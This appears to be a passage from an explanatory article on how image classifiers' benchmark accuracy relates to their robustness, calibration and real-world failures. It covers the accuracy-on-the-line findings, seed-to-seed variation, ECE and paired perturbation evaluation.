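Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. With slope s = 0.7 and intercept c = 0, a model that scores 90% on the usual test set scores about 82% on the new one, and a model that scores 99% scores about 95%. The models' ranking stays the same, but estimating s and c requires testing a few models on the new images.

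Miller and colleagues prove a version of this for simplified data in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The slope s falls below 1 if the shift moves the clouds closer together or makes each one wider. The proof also requires that the direction of the shift not depend on the model, which rules out an attacker who chooses the change to exploit the model's weaknesses.

### Where the line breaks

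The worst exception was a medical task in which models had to decide whether a patch of tissue contained a tumour. The new images came from a hospital that was not in the training data, with different staining and imaging. Models with 95% accuracy on the usual test set scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's images. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced this variation but did not remove it.

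Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 was another exception, with an R² of 0.44. The noise changes every pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to vary together. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory predicts. They also found straighter lines on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, so tests on small images may overstate the problem.

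Later researchers found cases where the line slopes downward. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, report several datasets on which a better score on the usual test can go with a worse one on the shifted test. On those datasets, a developer who picks the model with the best usual score will miss the models that do best on the shifted test. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to cause this inverse relationship.

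*ODP-Bench* (2025) tests algorithms that predict how well a model will do on shifted data. The algorithms failed on datasets whose groups are based on a strong but misleading link between a cue and a class, such as the link between chest drains and collapsed lungs. On groups without such a link, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.64 to 0.79 with the true results.

A developer may be able to check for a line without labelling new images. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which needs no labels, and compares that trend with the trend in accuracy.

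Even a nearly perfect line is little help in comparing models with similar scores. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across all models, an R² of 0.996 still leaves a typical model about one point off the line. That error hardly matters when one model scores 60% and another 90%, but it is too large to rank candidates half a point apart, which is the choice a developer usually faces.

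### Fifty copies of one network

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and other chance events in training. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on another image collection, on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and starting values for the fine-tuning. They then tested all 80 models on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

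Each cell gives the average accuracy and, after the ±, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet images | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| Brightness | 60.7% ± 0.3 | 72.3% ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

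The copies of ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on the original images, but their accuracy varies more than 20 times as much when the images are pixelated, with most copies scoring between 15% and 25%. Every confidence interval for the correlation between accuracy on the original images and on the pixelated ones included zero, so benchmark accuracy did not show which copy would do best under pixelation.

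BiT beats ResNet-50 on the original images and on every other test in the table, which fits the line reported by Miller and colleagues. Accuracy distinguishes the two designs but not copies of the same design. The copies also differ little under some conditions, so a developer who only cares about brightness, for example, would gain little from testing 50 of them.

A tester also could not use the copies' ranking under one ImageNet-C transformation to predict their ranking under another. With 50 copies the intervals are wide, so a moderate link is still possible. But this result and the changed rankings that Hu and colleagues found for JPEG compression are reasons to test the condition that matters in use rather than a convenient substitute.

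Copies of a model with the same accuracy score also make different mistakes. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels for 16% of ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with medical models, using ten copies of each. Copies of a model that detects eye disease caused by diabetes varied more in performance on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). The evidence is weaker for a model that classifies skin conditions. Its copies differed more than expected by chance on one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), but the probability of getting at least one result this unusual by chance in four tests is about 11%.

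### When confidence matches accuracy

Two copies of the eye model also differed in calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. The two copies' calibration was similar on the four cameras used in training, but it differed on the new camera.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there:

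ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Take a model that answers 1,000 questions in two bins:

| Answers | Average confidence | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 95% | 540 (90%) | 5 points |
| 400 | 60% | 280 (70%) | 10 points |

Its accuracy is 82%, and its ECE is

0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07

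A second model could also get 820 answers right but assign 99% confidence to every answer, including the wrong ones. Its ECE would be 0.17. Both models have the same benchmark accuracy, but an operator who sends low-confidence answers to a person can catch some of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

### Which qualities rise with accuracy

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine qualities, including accuracy, calibration error, number of parameters and three kinds of robustness. They tested robustness to adversarial attacks, to the transformations in ImageNet-C, and to unfamiliar styles such as sketches and silhouettes. For each kind, they divided a model's accuracy on the changed images by its accuracy on the originals, so that a model would not count as robust just because it was accurate on the originals.

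The results partly support the sceptic. More accurate models tended to keep more of their accuracy on unfamiliar styles and under attack, to rely less on the background, and to rely more on an object's shape than on its texture. They also had smaller gaps between classes. Most of the qualities improved together. The main exception was calibration, where more accurate models tended to have a lower error, but the correlation was not statistically significant.

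Correlations across 326 models can hide large differences between ways of building them. Hesse and colleagues therefore also compared matched groups. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard models and the second is for the alternative:

| Alternative to standard models | Accuracy | Share kept under ImageNet-C | Share kept on unfamiliar styles | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
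| First trained without labels, then fine-tuned | 0.81 / 0.84 | 0.67 / 0.73 | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.0034 / 0.0045 |
| Vision-language models | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.0044 / 0.0337 |
| Trained on adversarial examples | 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.66 / 0.62 | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.0056 / 0.0068 |
| A1, a recipe with 600 passes through the training data | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.50 / 0.06 | 0.52 / 0.31 | 0.0044 / 0.0030 |

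A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the vision-language models, even though on average they lost no accuracy on unfamiliar styles, while the standard models lost almost half of theirs. Their calibration error was also nearly eight times as high, which accuracy would not have revealed either. The calibration figures combine ECE with a second measure, so they are only useful for comparing models within the study.

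The A1 models have about the same benchmark accuracy as their counterparts but seem to keep only 6% of it under the ImageNet-C transformations. Hesse and colleagues suggest that their long training fits the A1 models too closely to the original kind of image. The drop is so large that a mistake in preparing the images for these models is also worth ruling out.

The study uses one test or a few for each quality and notes that other tests might lead to different conclusions. For instance, its fairness measure compares the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A model with small gaps between classes can still fail on a slice that cuts across them, such as night scenes.

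### What two accuracy figures leave open

Even a reliability test hides something if the tester reports only an average. A model may get 90% of the original images right and 85% of the altered ones. The obvious reading is that the change harmed 5% of the images. But some wrong answers may have become right, and each of those offsets a new error. If h is the share that went from right to wrong and r is the share that went from wrong to right, then

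h − r = 5%

Only 10% of the answers were wrong to begin with, so r, the share of answers gained, lies between 0% and 10%, and h, the share lost, lies between 5% and 15%. Out of 100 images, the model may have lost five correct answers and gained none, or lost 15 and gained ten. Sui and colleagues found that real models do gain some.

To find h, the tester has to know which original each altered image came from. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a tester cannot learn without this link, even with every prediction and its confidence. It considers a system that accepts an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold of 0.8.

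In their example, two images of the same class have original confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 in the right answer. Of the two altered images, one gets the right answer with a confidence of 0.6 and the other a wrong answer with 0.8. There are two ways to match them:

- If the 0.9 image became the 0.6 one, the system no longer accepts an answer that is still right. The error came from an image whose answer the system had not accepted before.
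- If the 0.9 image became the wrong answer, an accepted right answer turned into an accepted error, which is usually worse.

In both cases, one image stays right and one goes wrong, so we can't tell what happened to the accepted answer even from a count of these changes. Separate records do show how many errors the system accepts after the images are altered, because that number depends only on the altered images.

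Wei and colleagues prove that if the tester also knows how many images in each class were right both times, this gives the tightest possible limits on how many right answers lost acceptance. Separating unchanged wrong answers from changed ones does not tighten those limits further. It can tighten the limits on how many accepted right answers became accepted errors, and it did so in 195 of the 450 cases they examined. A tester who saves the image's file name with each prediction can match the predictions for each image and count both kinds of change directly.

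### From synthetic failures to real ones

The link between images also helps researchers choose which ones to test physically. Wei and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then photographed again under many camera and lighting conditions. They used half of these images for the evaluation and wanted to know which ones 44 classifiers would misclassify after recapture.

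For each image that a classifier originally got right, they made 18 altered copies, using nine transformations at two severities. They averaged the classifier's probability for the right class over the copies and put the images with the lowest averages first in line for a physical test. The table shows the share of real failures among the first 20% of images, for mild conditions, meaning those under which the classifiers still averaged at least 40% accuracy:

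| How the tester picks the 20% | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| Lowest confidence on the original image | 58% | 36% |
| Lowest average over 18 geometric and brightness changes | 60% | 37% |
| Lowest average over 18 ImageNet-C-style copies | 67% | 45% |

Synthetic failures therefore help predict real ones, but most of the gain over random choice is available from the original image alone. If 40 of 400 images fail when photographed from a screen, 80 physical tests would find about 27 of them if synthetic copies guide the choice of images, compared with about 23 if the model's confidence on the originals does.

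The information in the scores is specific to each image. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking became only slightly better than chance. Under the harshest print conditions, even the images' own scores were hardly better than chance. They first explored the method on the evaluation images, although its advantage over plain confidence remained when they swapped the two halves of the data. People have not yet checked whether the recaptured images still show their labelled class, so some failures may not be real.

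This is evidence about which images will fail, but it doesn't establish which model is better or how often a model will fail in use. Wei and colleagues used summaries of the synthetic results to predict a model's overall performance on recaptured images, but the gains depended on what they predicted and which baseline they used. The scenes that Sorokin and Friedl rebuilt in a real car don't settle these questions either.

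However, a good score on artificial changes is weak evidence of how a model will handle a different kind of change. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports that even methods that did very well on synthetic tasks showed large performance gaps on WILDS, a benchmark of ten real-world datasets that include satellite images and tissue slides. The vision-language models in the study by Hesse and colleagues were slightly worse than standard models under artificial blur and noise but far better on sketches and other unfamiliar styles.

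### Retraining on the failures

After finding failures, a natural next step is to add them to the training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tests this on two vision-language models, using images whose misleading cues had caused errors. The researchers varied the share of these images in the training set from none to all, with ordinary images making up the rest. They kept some types of cue entirely out of training, so a model could not pass the test by memorising them.

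As the share of training images with misleading cues rose, both models got better at handling types of cue they had not seen in training. That is encouraging, but both models also got worse on ordinary images. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common misleading cues are in use. For example, if accuracy rises by 20 points on images with misleading cues and falls by two points on all others, overall accuracy improves only when more than about 9% of images contain such cues.

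Training on adversarial examples is a much older repair of the same kind, since it also involves searching for failures and training the model on them. In the comparison by Hesse and colleagues, it raised the share of their accuracy that models kept under attack from 12% to 52%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, and the share kept on ImageNet-C did not improve. Yan and colleagues likewise found that retraining helped mainly against the kind of change used in training.

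On ordinary photographs, the best positive result is Zhang and colleagues' bicycle detector, although part of its gain may come from the change in training method. Such methods can look better than they are. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* describes how DomainBed, an earlier benchmark, tested 14 algorithms meant to help models cope with new kinds of images and showed that most of the reported gains came from inconsistent test procedures.

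The line found by Miller and colleagues is a fairer baseline for judging a repair. With the slope of 0.7 used above, a model that improves from 90% to 92% on the usual test set should rise from about 82% to 84% on the new images without any special treatment. If retraining on failures brings it to 84%, the developer could probably have got the same result by adding ordinary training data. If it reaches 88%, the failures have contributed to the improvement.

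Chance can also look like a repair. Retraining usually changes the random seed, and the copies of ResNet-50 varied under heavy pixelation with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The difference between two such copies has a standard deviation of

√2 × 2.4 ≈ 3.4 points

If a developer retrains that network once on pixelated images it failed on and its score rises by six points, the gain may be due only to the random seed.
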